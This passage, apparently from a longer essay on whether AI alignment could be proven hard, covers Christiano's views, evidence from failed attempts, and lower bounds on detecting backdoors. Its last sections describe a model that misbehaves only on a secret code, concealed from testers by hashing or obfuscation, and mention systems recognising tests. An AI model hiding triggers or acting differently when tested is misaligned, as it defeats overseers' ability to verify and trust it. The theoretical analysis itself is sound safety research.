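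Christiano doubts that anyone has identified a common cause of failure. In the interview, he says that when he proposed ways to verify models or train them against attacks, researchers at MIRI told him these don't address "the real essence of the problem". He wants to know how they established what that essence is, given that few serious candidate solutions had yet been tried and failed.

Christiano also has a general reason for optimism. He thinks that many randomly generated problems about algorithms are impossible, and that most of the others can be solved with one, ten or a hundred years of effort. Clearly stated problems that are possible but require an enormous effort are rare, in his view, though factoring large numbers may be one. Bergal (2019) summarizes his view as being that many algorithmic problems are "either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible".

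The results of 2026 fit this fairly well. Researchers and AI systems settled Valiant's conjecture after 47 years and found the exponent of matrix multiplication 57 years after Strassen's first improvement. P versus NP is still open after 55 years. But the pattern concerns precisely stated problems, and nobody has stated alignment that precisely. Christiano expects that if alignment is very hard, the most likely reason is that all its clean versions are impossible. A messier version might still be achievable with a lot of work.

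A perfectly scalable method could turn an arbitrarily advanced AI into an equally advanced aligned one. Christiano wouldn't necessarily be alarmed by a proof that no such method exists, because it might still be possible to do this almost all the time. He would want to know how large the remaining gap was.

### What failures and progress can show

Twenty years of failed attempts can be strong or weak evidence that a problem is impossible, depending on how likely they were to succeed if it was solvable. Suppose someone initially gives impossibility a 50% chance. If a solvable problem would have had a 10% chance of being solved each year, twenty years of failure raise the probability of impossibility to 89%. If the yearly chance was 1%, twenty years of failure raise it to only 55%.

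Nobody knows the right figure for alignment. Few people worked on the problem in its early years, and they had no powerful systems to study. Christiano says that problems often seem intractable after a few attempts but are solved after ten years of work. The refuted hardness assumptions also showed that experts can overlook an idea for decades. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares possible levels of difficulty with famous achievements and open problems. It argues that the evidence so far doesn't rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, and expresses some scepticism that it is as hard as P versus NP.

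Measured progress is more informative if it relates effort to capability. Suppose developers record how many hours of work it takes to bring a system's rate of serious failures below one in a million. They need 100, 200 and 400 hours for systems that can complete 1-hour, 10-hour and 100-hour tasks, respectively. If the trend continues, a system that can complete 10,000-hour tasks will require 1,600 hours of work. If they had instead needed 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 hours, the same extrapolation would give ten billion hours.

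The second series would be a good reason to stop relying on those methods. Neither series would establish a lower bound, because a new method could break the trend. The first wouldn't guarantee success, since systems might begin to recognize the tests, or a new kind of failure might appear only in more capable systems.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety claims are conjectures that must survive severe tests. On this view, the 0.1% of cases in which a system failed are more informative than its benchmark score of 99.9%. One such failure can disprove a claim that the system never behaves in a certain way, but no number of failures can prove that every possible system would behave that way.

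### The most attainable result

Lower bounds are easiest to prove for methods with limited access to a system. Suppose an AI behaves well unless its input contains a secret 40-bit code, chosen at random from about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A tester who sees only the outputs gets ordinary responses until a test contains the code. The chance of finding it in T tests is at most T/2^40, which is about 0.09% for a billion tests.

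This small theorem meets several of the requirements. It has a growing quantity (the length of the code) and a resource (the number of tests), and it relies on no unproved assumption. It covers every strategy for choosing tests, including any that a superintelligent tester might devise. A similar argument can give lower bounds on how often a method must consult human judges, if their verdicts on different cases are unrelated.

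The bound doesn't cover testers who read the program, since they could find the code there. Cryptography can extend it to some of these testers. The program can store a hash of a much longer code and compare it with the hash of each input. If the hash function is secure, reading the program doesn't reveal the code.

But the tester may not need the code. Christiano discusses models that check for a condition that is easy to recognize but hard to produce. One idea is to test such a model on "pseudo inputs", which means pretending that the condition holds and seeing what the model would do. In the example, the tester could change the program so that the comparison always succeeds, watch it misbehave, and delete the part responsible. Other constructions can hide even the comparison if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The result would then cover more kinds of inspection, but only for systems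 that someone had built to defeat inspection.

Bounds of this kind, unconditional for testing and conditional for inspection, are the most likely to be proved because the techniques already exist. They could show that a company cannot justify trusting a system based on tests alone, however many it runs. They would not show whether ordinary training ever produces such triggers, or whether a different design could exclude them. Showing that alignment is hard for every method would require a proof that every sufficiently capable system contains something like the secret code, and nobody has proposed a way to do that.
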